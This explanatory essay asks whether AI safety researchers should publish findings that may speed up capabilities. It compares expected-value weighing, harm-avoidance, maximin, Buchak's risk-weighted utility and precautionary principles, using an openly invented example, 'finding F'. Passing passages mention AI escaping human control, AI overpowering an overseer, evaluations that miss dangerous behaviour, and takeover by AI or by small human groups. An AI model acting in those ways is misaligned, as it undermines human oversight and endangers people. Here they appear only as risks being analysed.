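# Weighing benefits against harms, or avoiding harm, when deciding whether to publish AI research

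## The publication decision and the two ways of judging it

AI safety researchers sometimes learn things that could also make AI more powerful or easier to misuse, and they then have to decide whether to publish. Suppose a researcher works out how a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot, trained on huge amounts of text) finds and reuses something from a few pages earlier in a document. If the finding is published, other safety researchers could use it to check a model before a company sells it, but an engineer with no interest in safety could also use it to design a model that handles longer documents or runs on cheaper hardware.

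Anthropic, an AI company, published research on induction heads, small components inside language models that continue patterns from earlier in a text. In December 2022 the designers of H3, an architecture meant to handle longer texts than the standard one, credited that research with inspiring part of their design. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the episode on the online forum LessWrong, guesses that H3 will not bring powerful AI much closer, but the episode still left its author more worried about publishing.

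One way to decide whether to publish a paper is to weigh its possible benefits against its possible harms and publish if the benefits are larger. The other is to avoid causing harm, or to keep it very small, even if that means giving up some benefits.

Safety research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend and not cause serious harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides it into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting misuse and hidden behaviour), alignment (dealing with the systems' own aims) and systemic safety (addressing risks from the wider setting, such as malicious use).

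Capabilities are what AI systems can do across many tasks, apart from whether they do it safely. A capability externality is an increase in capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as an example. A researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, but a more accurate model is also better at most other things. Work on honesty, or on calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its success rate), improves safety with less effect on general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat capabilities as bad in themselves, because a more intelligent model may avoid accidents, though it may also do more damage.

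A timeline is the time left until very powerful AI exists. Timelines matter here because safety researchers need that time, and a capability externality can shorten it.

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another team is going to publish the same finding next month, publishing today brings the effects forward by a month. People disagree about how much weight a researcher may give this. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accept that a publication does less damage if an attacker would have discovered the knowledge independently, but they reject the excuse that another researcher would soon have published it. They think a researcher should instead ask which decision would be good if the whole field made it.

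### Expected value, the harm-avoidance rule and finding F

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, v₁ is its value, and so on for all n outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 1. Someone who judges by expected value calculates this total for each available action and chooses the one with the highest.

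Benefits and harms can only be summed if they are measured in the same unit, and a safety paper's effects usually aren't. A paper might give researchers better tools for checking models but leave six weeks less to prepare for powerful AI. A convenient common unit is catastrophe probability, the chance that advanced AI causes an irreversible disaster. Better tools count as a benefit because they lower this probability, and lost time counts as a harm because it raises it.

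A harm-avoidance rule forbids a researcher from taking any action that could cause harm, or more than a small amount of harm, whatever its benefits. A critic commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 LessWrong post, described the principle as "don't do X if it has any negative effects", however many positive ones it has, and called it "extremely weird". The post itself was less strict. It allowed that circumstances might require someone to speed up AI, but asked for a much higher standard of evidence first.

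In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher must decide whether to publish a finding, F. Publishing F has an 80% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points, because others would use F to make AI safer. It has a 20% chance of raising that probability by 0.015 percentage points, because others would use F to build stronger systems sooner. Withholding F leaves the probability unchanged. If the probability were 10%, publishing would change it to either 9.990% or 10.015%.

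The expected change from publishing is

0.8 × (−0.010) + 0.2 × (+0.015) = −0.008 + 0.003 = −0.005 percentage points.

That is a fall of one chance in 20,000. The expected change from withholding is zero, so a researcher who judges by expected value publishes F. A researcher who follows the strict harm-avoidance rule withholds it, because publishing could make things worse.

These numbers are invented, and no real finding comes with such a neat list of outcomes, but the example shows which changes affect the verdict under each way of judging. If the good outcome were a hundred times better, or the chance of harm were 1% instead of 20%, the expected-value case for publishing would be overwhelming, but the strict rule would still forbid it. A looser rule that tolerates a little harm could allow F to be published, depending on where it sets the limit and whether the limit applies to the size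 of the harm, its probability or both.

Now suppose there is a 60% chance that another team publishes F at almost the same time, whatever this researcher does. Her decision then accounts for only 40% of the expected effect. The expected change shrinks to −0.002 points but stays negative, because the benefit and the harm shrink by the same proportion. The "someone else will do it" argument therefore makes her decision matter less but doesn't reverse it. To reverse it, she would need a reason to think that the other team's version would spread the benefit and the harm in different proportions.

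The assumption that withholding changes nothing is the least realistic part of the example. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) give three reasons why secrecy does harm. Alignment probably needs many people who build on one another's work, newcomers can't read documents that circulate among friends, and authors check their results more carefully when they expect others to read them. In a real calculation, these losses would count against withholding, which would no longer score zero. Unlike publication, though, withholding can be reversed later.

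### How the question arose

Machine learning, the field behind current AI, developed with open publication as the norm. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point to researchers' backlash against the closed-access journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* and to leading conferences that were moving towards open review and asking authors for code and data. Openness lets researchers build on each other's results and spreads the benefits more widely.

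Doubts about publishing AI research openly became visible around 2018. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, decided to keep most of its new results internal by default. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, its text generator, for fear of misuse. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI, has two principles that conflict on this question. One is that AI research should stay "open and accessible to all", and the other is that restricting publication is prudent where misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety.

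Researchers were more open to some kind of check on publication than the field's habits suggest. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in the autumn of 2019. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications before publishing. Only 17% of the people contacted answered, so the figure is rough. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, first required authors to submit statements about the impact of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

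Most of this early debate was about people who would deliberately use AI to do harm, with fake news, impersonation or drones. Shevlane and Dafoe limited their analysis to that kind of harm. Safety researchers were also increasingly worried that safety research might hasten the arrival of AI that people cannot control, even if nobody intended harm. To address this, Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers in 2022 to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and to show that it improves the balance between the two. As a more cautious approach, they suggested that safety research should aim to avoid capability externalities altogether, since plenty of other people were already working on capabilities.

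The argument grew sharper in 2023 with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which was aimed mainly at people who deliberately advanced capabilities and said that this would help alignment. It argued that anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% should regard faster public progress as "obviously bad". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that slower was generally better, and replied with estimates of how much safety work speeds up AI progress and what would be lost by avoiding the risk. A post from the other side, *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, complained that fear of shortening timelines had made people afraid to publish even alignment work, and that the resulting slowdown was too small to be worth it. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks were having a similar argument about their own papers.

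Steven Byrnes, replying to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, defended deciding case by case. He publishes some ideas and keeps others to himself, finds the process "super annoying and stressful", and expects never to know whether he chose right. He also mentioned the pull of the medical maxim "first, do no harm", which a tally of harms and benefits can miss. Some people object to publishing because they want to avoid doing harm, not because they think the harms would outweigh the benefits.

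The question is still open. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as a mutual interest, but warns that sharing methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research themselves, describes the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders as unsettled for these systems, and notes that no public benchmark yet measures it for agents that run the whole research process.

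### Publishing research and releasing a model

A paper contains ideas, methods and results, while a trained model is a file, often very large, that holds the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without understanding how it works. Someone who has only the paper must first rebuild the model, which takes skill and sometimes a lot of money.

An author can stop at any of several steps between the bare idea and a working product. Shevlane and Dafoe list these steps as basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Leaving out the code makes a paper harder for unskilled attackers and defenders alike to use. The protection may not last, since publication often prompts other people to write the missing parts.

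Researchers already treat these steps differently. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84% of respondents said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The survey is seven years old, and the models of 2019 could do far less than today's, but the gap is wide. OpenAI made the same distinction when it published the GPT-2 paper immediately but withheld the full model.

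Finding F is a piece of knowledge, like most of what safety researchers must decide whether to publish. Arguments about whether companies should give away their models therefore apply to it only partly. Someone could consistently want every paper on F published and still oppose giving away any powerful model.

### Neither way of judging fixes the answer in advance

Judging by expected value does not always favor publishing. With the two effect sizes in finding F, publishing comes out ahead only when the chance of the good outcome is above 60%. At 60%, the expected benefit and harm cancel (0.6 × 0.010 = 0.4 × 0.015). If a researcher lowers her estimate from 80% to 55%, the expected change becomes +0.00125 points, so by expected value she should withhold F. Only her confidence in F has changed, and in practice nobody knows such a probability to within 25 percentage points.

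Weighing can also lead to partial publication. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how fragile AI search tools are, and its authors admit that manipulators could repurpose their methods. They published the measurements, reasoning that a market for such manipulation already exists and that defenders need the figures more than attackers do. They withheld the templates for generating content, which would have made misuse easier.

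Caution can also be a reason to publish. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) takes the thoroughly precautionary view that researchers should examine every claim that a system is safe as though it were false, because some failures would be irreversible. He concludes that safety research needs more openness about methods than ordinary AI research does, so that outsiders can find the mistakes. For information too dangerous to share freely, he proposes four levels of disclosure. Whittlestone and Ovadya likewise count secrecy among the risks, since it can leave control over AI with a few wealthy groups and nations. They use "prudence" in a sense that includes weighing the risks of research against its benefits.

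Suppose researchers find that a test several companies rely on fails to detect a dangerous kind of behaviour. Publishing the finding would tell careless developers how to pass the test, but withholding it would leave careful developers trusting a test that doesn't work. A rule against causing harm is unclear here until someone decides whether withholding the finding can count as causing harm.

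## What "minimising risk" can mean

A researcher who decides to minimise risk still has to choose a rule, because "minimising risk" can mean several different rules, and they lead to different decisions about whether to publish finding F. Publishing F has an 80% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by 0.015 percentage points, while withholding F leaves the probability unchanged.

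### Cautious rules applied to finding F

The strict harm-avoidance rule requires her to withhold F. So does maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because the worst outcome of publishing is −0.015 and the worst outcome of withholding is 0. Neither rule considers how likely each outcome is. They give different answers only when withholding could also turn out badly. If keeping F secret might raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.020 points, a follower of maximin would publish, but the strict rule would still forbid publishing.

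The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what an option delivers and the best that any option could have delivered. Withholding F has a regret of 0.010 if F would have helped, and publishing it has a regret of 0.015 if F would have done harm. Publishing has the larger possible regret, so she withholds F.

Maximin and minimax regret agree about F only because of the numbers. If the possible benefit were 0.020 instead of 0.010, withholding would carry the larger regret, so minimax regret would favour publishing, while maximin would still favour withholding. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel notes that different authors have proposed each of these rules as what precaution means, and objects that one principle cannot be identical to two conflicting rules.

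Other forms of caution allow some harm. If she caps the chance of harm at 25%, she publishes F, which has a 20% chance of doing harm, but she withholds it if the cap is 10%. A cap on probability doesn't account for how bad the harm would be, so she might cap the size of the harm instead, which is closer to Dan Hendrycks's advice to keep capability externalities minimal. A cap on each paper also lets risk build up across papers. Ten independent findings like F would each fall under the 25% cap, but the chance that at least one of them does harm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

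She could also keep the sum from the expected-value calculation and give harms extra weight. If harms count w times as much as benefits, publishing is worth

0.8 × 0.010 − w × 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.008 − 0.003w.

This stays positive until w reaches 8/3, or about 2.7, so someone who counts harms double publishes F, while someone who counts them triple withholds it.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

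The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out a more general way of giving extra weight to bad outcomes. To the values and probabilities of the expected-value sum, Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds the person's attitude to risk, which she represents with a function r. To use it, list the outcomes from worst to best. Start with the value of the worst outcome, which is the least one can get. Then add each step up from one outcome to the next, multiplied by r of the chance of getting at least that far:

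REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, u₂ the value of the next worst, and P₂ the chance of doing at least as well as u₂. The function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a gain with an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64, and Buchak calls the person "risk-avoidant".

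In her own example, a man chooses between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a start-up that could be worth anything from 1 to 7, with an expected value of 4.01. If he maximises expected value, he joins the start-up. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only 3.10 to him, so he takes the job.

For finding F, the worst outcome is −0.015 and there is an 80% chance of doing 0.025 better than that. The value of publishing is then:

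- with r(p) = p: −0.015 + 0.8 × 0.025 = +0.005
- with r(p) = p²: −0.015 + 0.64 × 0.025 = +0.001
- with r(p) = p³: −0.015 + 0.512 × 0.025 = −0.0022

Withholding is always worth 0, so a moderately risk-avoidant researcher publishes F and a more risk-avoidant one withholds it. The decision changes at r(0.8) = 0.6.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, but not all are. When a decision affects people whose attitudes we don't know, she argues, we should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. A researcher whose paper could affect everyone alive might therefore think she should use something like p³ and withhold F.

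### Catastrophe or no catastrophe

All of these calculations treat a change in the probability of catastrophe as if it were an outcome, but nobody experiences a rise of 0.015 percentage points. In Buchak's theory, the description of an outcome has to include everything the person cares about. If our researcher cares about whether AI causes a catastrophe, there are two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, which we can give the values 0 and 1.

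If the probability of catastrophe is 10% when she withholds F, the expected fall of 0.005 points makes it 9.995% when she publishes.

Under maximin she can no longer choose, because the worst outcome of each option is an equally bad catastrophe. Minimax regret also gives a tie. Publishing F could cause a catastrophe that silence would have avoided, or silence could allow one that F would have prevented, and the regret is 1 in both cases.

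The other rules now favour publishing. Giving harm extra weight doesn't change the ranking, since the weight multiplies both the 9.995% chance of catastrophe from publishing and the 10% chance from withholding. In Buchak's formula the worst outcome contributes 0, so each option's score is r applied to its chance of avoiding catastrophe. With r(p) = p³, which counted against publishing in the earlier case, publishing now scores 0.90005³ = 0.72912 and withholding scores 0.9³ = 0.72900.

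This holds for any numbers. Suppose the bad outcome has value b, the good outcome has a higher value g, and q is the chance of the good one. Then

REU = b + r(q)(g − b).

As long as r keeps rising, a higher q gives a higher score. Expected value also rises with q, so it ranks the options in the same order. With two outcomes, then, any rule that ranks options higher when the worse outcome is less likely gives the same ranking as expected value.

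| Rule | Outcomes described as changes in probability | Outcomes described as catastrophe or none |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | publish | publish |
| Maximin | withhold | tie |
| Minimax regret | withhold | tie |
| Harms count triple | withhold | publish |
| Buchak's formula, r(p) = p² | publish | publish |
| Buchak's formula, r(p) = p³ | withhold | publish |

The verdicts differ because the earlier calculations left out the danger that already existed. Buchak (2023) warns about this in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* Someone who maximises expected value can replace a risky background with its average without error, but someone with a different attitude to risk cannot. Publishing F is a small change to a gamble that everyone is already taking, one with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

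### Total risk and the risk one adds

A researcher can therefore minimise the total risk of catastrophe or minimise the risk she adds herself, and in the case of F these goals require opposite decisions. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) study the same distinction in charitable giving. They argue that being risk-averse about one's own contribution conflicts with benevolence, meaning the desire for the world to go better.

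Their argument uses stochastic dominance. Option B stochastically dominates option A if B gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose that without my action, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, making the world worth 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, making it worth 10 or 21. B is better for the world, since it offers an even chance of 10 or 21 instead of 10 or 20. But if I dislike risk in my own contribution, I may well prefer the certain 10 from option A to the even chance of 0 or 21 from option B.

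Publishing F dominates withholding it in this sense, because it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 90.005%. A researcher who withholds F to be certain that she adds no risk herself accepts a slightly higher chance of catastrophe.

The results get worse when many people reason this way. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but has a small harmful side effect, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If the side effect is small enough, a donor who dislikes risk in her own contribution chooses the safe project. If both donors do this, they save four lives and cause the side effect twice, whereas choosing both risky projects would have saved four lives for certain without the side effects.

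Findings in AI safety are rarely linked so neatly, but a large number of independent findings has a similar effect. Suppose a hundred researchers each hold a finding like F and the effects simply add up. If they all withhold their findings, the probability of catastrophe stays at 10%. If they all publish, it falls on average to 9.5%. The expected number of harmful findings is 20, and the probability of catastrophe rises above 10% only if more than 40 are harmful, which has about a one in a million chance of happening. The calculation fails if the findings are not independent, for example if all hundred researchers have underestimated how much safety work speeds up AI progress. If every finding did harm, the probability of catastrophe would rise to 11.5%.

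Someone who dislikes risk in her own contribution also has a reason not to work on catastrophic risk. Hilary Greaves made this point to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, arguing that humanity either goes extinct early or it doesn't, and that one person's work has a minuscule chance of changing the outcome. If our researcher wanted to be confident of doing good herself, she would probably have chosen another field.

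Another difficulty is deciding what counts as doing nothing. Withholding F scored 0 because we measured every outcome against it. In machine learning, though, publishing is the normal thing to do, so we could just as well give publishing the score of 0. Withholding F then has an 80% chance of making things worse by 0.010 and a 20% chance of making them better by 0.015. Although F is exactly as dangerous as before, under maximin she now publishes, because the worst result of withholding is −0.010. She also publishes under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p³, where withholding scores −0.010 + 0.008 × 0.025 = −0.0098.

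*Better difference-making views* describes ways of caring about one's own contribution that are meant to avoid such problems. One is to let every option serve as a baseline, not just inaction. This may save the general approach, but it removes withholding's special status as the safe choice, which made the approach attractive to cautious researchers.

Greaves and colleagues do not call it wrong to care about one's own contribution. Benevolence may not be all that matters morally, and someone who thinks causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one has a separate reason to withhold F.

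### When there are more than two outcomes

The agreement between Buchak's formula and expected value depends on sorting every future into two groups. "Catastrophe" might cover both human extinction and a disaster from which people partly recover, and publishing a finding can make one more likely and the other less. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the lesser disaster 50 and a good future 100. If the researcher withholds the finding, the probabilities of these outcomes are 5%, 5% and 90%. If she publishes it, they are 5.10%, 4.79% and 90.11%.

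Publishing lowers the total chance of disaster and has the higher expected value, 92.505 against 92.500. But with r(p) = p³, withholding scores slightly higher, 79.319 against 79.317. A risk-avoidant researcher could reasonably withhold this finding to keep the chance of extinction down. However, I chose the figures carefully to make expected value and the formula disagree, and both would have favoured publishing if the chance of the lesser disaster had fallen slightly more.

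Aversion to total risk can also strengthen the case for safety work. Buchak compares three charities with the same expected value. One lowers the chance of a terrible event, another slightly improves ordinary life, and the third raises the chance of something wonderful. A risk-avoidant donor ranks them in that order. However, if nuclear war remains possible whatever the donor does, a donor who follows maximin prefers a small benefit that people would enjoy even during the war to a large cut in the chance of war, because only the benefit improves the worst case.

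### The precautionary principle

Environmental policy has a long-running version of this dispute, over the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong form. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. Applied to F, this lets a researcher hold the finding back before anyone has proved that it would speed up AI. Critics call the weak form trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

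In the strong form, uncertainty is a reason to act. As Buchak words it, if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, summarises the idea as "Avoid steps that will create a risk of harm", which is close to the strict harm-avoidance rule.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Publishing F might hasten dangerous AI, and withholding it might leave a company unable to spot a dangerous model.

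One repair is to ignore threats below some threshold of evidence, but Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own dangers pass the threshold. In Finding F, for example, publishing has a 20% chance of leaving the world worse off than withholding, and withholding has an 80% chance of leaving it worse off than publishing. The principle forbids both if the threshold is 10%, but only withholding if it is 25%.

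Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, answers that the strong form shifts the burden of proof and does not demand the removal of all risk or ignore trade-offs. He values it because it makes firms study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. Under a similar burden, AI researchers would have to investigate how F could advance capabilities before publishing it. That seems sensible, but someone would still have to decide how much reassurance is enough.

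The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) defends a narrower principle. He would apply maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls: people lack reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and some outcomes are unacceptable. He thinks climate change plausibly meets all three. Finding F meets the third and perhaps the first, but not the second, because a safety researcher cares a great deal about its possible gain, a lower chance of catastrophe.

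Steel reports that Gardiner's later work also requires the precaution to be certain to avert the catastrophe. Withholding F falls far short of this, since it leaves the probability of catastrophe at 10%. The narrow principle fits a different kind of finding, one that has almost no use for safety and could plausibly lead to disaster. Steel objects that such cases are easy and many rules agree about them, so they teach us little about the hard ones.

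Steel thinks the answer to Sunstein is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk it addresses. A ban is then only one of many possible responses. He adds that this idea needs more development, because even a modest precaution can do enough harm to count as a threat itself. Full secrecy looks disproportionate for F because it prevents an expected harm of 0.003 points but gives up an expected benefit of 0.008. We had to compare the harm with the benefit to reach that conclusion, so a proportionate precautionary principle already involves a good deal of weighing.

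### Unknown probabilities

The best remaining reason for this kind of caution is that nobody knows whether the 80% is right. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to focus on bad scenarios. One is risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when we know the probabilities. The other is ambiguity aversion, deciding pessimistically when we cannot settle on precise probabilities.

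Buchak explains ambiguity aversion with a rule called α-maximin. Someone using the rule calculates an option's expected value under every probability that seems credible, then takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest results, giving the highest weight α and the lowest weight 1 − α. An α below 0.5 means aversion to ambiguity, and an α of 0 means judging each option by its lowest expected value alone.

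If p is the chance that F helps, publishing has an expected value of 0.025p − 0.015. Suppose the researcher can say only that p lies between 50% and 90%. The expected value then lies between −0.0025 and +0.0075, and the α-maximin value is

(1 − α)(−0.0025) + α(0.0075) = −0.0025 + 0.010α.

She publishes if α is above 0.25 and withholds if it is below. Describing the outcomes as catastrophe or no catastrophe doesn't remove the disagreement this time. If the probability of catastrophe without F is 10%, publishing puts it between 9.9925% and 10.0025%, so she doesn't know whether publishing raises or lowers it. If better evidence ruled out every value of p below 65%, she would publish however averse to ambiguity she was.

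Whether ambiguity aversion is rational is disputed. One difficulty arises when decisions are made in stages. An ambiguity-averse researcher might plan to show F to a few colleagues and publish if they find it useful, then decide not to publish even though they found it useful, because she now sees the remaining uncertainty differently. The economist Klaus Nehring concedes that such difficulties are disconcerting but doubts that they are fatal. He suggests that if ambiguity aversion is rational, we may just have to get used to them.

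The 10% is no more certain than the 80%, and this can reverse the cautious verdict. Suppose there are two credible views of AI. On the optimistic view, publishing F raises the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 5.0025%. On the pessimistic view, it lowers the probability from 20% to 19.9925%. Someone with an α of 0 considers only the pessimistic view, so she publishes F as insurance in case AI is more dangerous than people hope.

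If F instead helps on the optimistic view and does harm on the pessimistic one, the worst figure is 20% without F and 20.0025% with it, so she withholds F. This could happen if AI is dangerous mainly because it is arriving too fast, and F would speed it up. A researcher who wants to be cautious about unknown probabilities therefore has to ask whether F would help or hurt if the pessimists are right about AI.

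## The argument for weighing benefits against harms

For a safety researcher who wants the total risk of catastrophe to be as low as possible, the case for weighing is short. It has four premises:

1. Withholding research has effects too. When authors don't share safety work, fewer people use it and the field builds on it more slowly.
2. A single unit, catastrophe probability, can measure both the benefits and the harms of safety research.
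3. Uncertainty affects both sides, so an uncertain harm deserves no more belief than an equally uncertain benefit.
4. Almost all useful work has some bad effect.

If all four are true, a researcher who counts only harms will turn down work that would lower the total risk. Finding F is an example, since publishing it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points on average.

Paul Christiano relied on several of these premises in 2023 when he defended his own research. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it had done net harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters even when somebody else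 would eventually have done it. If his work had sped up AI, he said, that was a negative effect that "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". He added that most things have some negative effects, and gave LessWrong, the forum they were arguing on, as an example.

### What withholding costs

The longest list of drawbacks of holding back comes from *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay by the pseudonymous LessWrong user 307th. It separates three ways of slowing AI down: governments can force everyone to slow down, companies can agree to do so together, or people who worry about AI can each avoid anything that might speed it up. 307th calls the last of these "individual withdrawal" and argues only against that. It affects only the people who worry, so the rest of the field carries on without them.

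Researchers who keep alignment results from the companies building the strongest systems lose the readers best placed to use them. If they also stop talking freely to one another, their work gets worse. And if they avoid every topic that might bear on capabilities, they may avoid the promising ones, because knowing how to build an aligned general intelligence includes knowing how to build a general intelligence. 307th argues that when people worried about AI leave AI companies or never join them, alignment researchers have fewer jobs and lose access to computing power and the newest models, and fewer eminent AI scientists can vouch for the danger when a government considers a pause.

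MIRI kept results out of print, and an insider quoted by 307th recalled that its researchers also held back in conversation with other alignment researchers, for fear that their way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and speed up work there. The insider later thought they had lacked the evidence to justify this and should have shared more. That is one person's judgement, and outsiders can't check it without knowing what was kept secret.

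Refusing to investigate also has risks. The critic who had posed the dilemma about RLHF also compared some safety experiments to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano replied that many such experiments, such as watching a weak AI overpower a weak overseer, add no real danger. Others do, such as training a model on tasks close to dangerous ones to learn how near it is to a dangerous ability. For those, he thought the question "ultimately comes down to a cost-benefit analysis", and he weighed the danger they add against the danger of AI systems being able to cause a catastrophe without anyone having checked.

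A company's safety work can also help when rivals adopt it, which they can't do if it stays secret. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that other companies might adopt.

Even people who favour secrecy accept that it has drawbacks. One, who urged safety researchers to keep their ideas private, admitted that alignment is harder to solve without public communication. He still preferred secrecy to casual posting because he thought alignment research needs more serial time (calendar time for steps that must be done in sequence) than capabilities research does.

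So the first premise is safe, but it doesn't establish how large the drawbacks are. 307th's essay is weakest here, because it lists many drawbacks of withdrawal but doesn't estimate how much withdrawal slows AI. Some of the drawbacks are also disputed. One commenter thought that the public trusts warnings more when they come from people whose salaries don't depend on an AI company, and named the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. 307th answered that both had earned their standing by publishing capabilities research.

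### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes found the essay's tone annoying but took its points seriously enough to restate them "without the sass". His main objection was that it argued against a position few people hold. He hoped everyone agreed that important decisions call for weighing costs and benefits, and that the answer depends on the circumstances. In his view, people disagree about the answer in particular cases.

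Byrnes gives a case in which weighing benefits against harms favours not publishing. Suppose a researcher has an idea that, if correct, anyone building powerful AI is bound to discover along the way. She can keep thinking about it privately, then openly discuss the safety work that depends on it once someone else publishes it. He calls not publishing "a clear win" in such cases.

When another team might publish finding F at the same time, both the benefit and the harm of publishing it shrink. In Byrnes's case, the researcher avoids all of the speed-up but keeps part of the benefit, because she can do safety work on the idea in private. His reasoning is weaker if the safety work needs many people, since they would all have to wait.

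Byrnes was probably right that few people reject weighing in principle, but 307th's response to him came close to rejecting it. 307th wrote that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines altogether and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI. Unlike the harm-avoidance rule, which ignores benefits, this advice ignores one of the main harms. Byrnes pointed out that timelines matter because they affect the risk from AI. Some actions shorten timelines a great deal for almost no safety benefit, and a researcher who has decided in advance not to consider timelines won't notice when her own action is one of them.

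### One unit for different disasters

Estimating how much better tools and lost time change the probability of a catastrophe is difficult, though Christiano and others have tried. Safety research also poses a different problem, because it can make one kind of disaster less likely and another more likely.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, collected several examples in *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*. In one, AI policy researcher Helen Toner says that if only a few companies build advanced AI, it is easier for them to coordinate and for governments to regulate them, but a very powerful technology then belongs to very few people. She notes that such concentrations of power have usually turned out badly. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the right policy depends heavily on which danger is more likely, and that well-informed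 people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

A technical finding can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Suppose a method makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably. Publishing it lowers the chance that an AI escapes human control by 0.010 percentage points, but raises the chance that a small group uses obedient AI to seize power by 0.008 points. If the two disasters are equally bad, publishing lowers the total risk by 0.002 points. If the seizure of power is one and a half times as bad, the 0.008-point increase counts as 0.012, and publishing raises the weighted total by 0.002 points.

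Researchers cannot determine by experiment how much weight to give each benefit or harm. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, takes seriously the possibility that a takeover by humans would be worse than a takeover by AI. He also notes that future AIs may matter morally, in which case some methods of controlling them would themselves be harmful.

The premise holds on a modest reading. Calculating expected value requires a common scale, on which a researcher can give different disasters different values. A looser harm-avoidance rule also requires such a scale, because keeping harm below a limit means measuring it. But she can rely on the probability of catastrophe alone only when the possible disasters are about equally bad. Otherwise, two people who value the disasters differently can agree on every fact about a finding and still disagree about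 whether to publish it.

### Belief in harms and belief in benefits

307th thinks that cautious people judge harms and benefits differently for psychological reasons. Loss aversion makes them fear making AI more dangerous more than they would enjoy making it safer. Status quo bias also plays a part, because people feel responsible for a problem when they act but not when they leave things alone. 307th also thinks that fear distorts estimates of probability, so that frightened people doubt an uncertain benefit but believe an equally uncertain harm. For example, they dismiss the idea that capabilities researchers who worry about AI make the danger more credible to others, but readily accept that one capabilities paper brings disaster closer.

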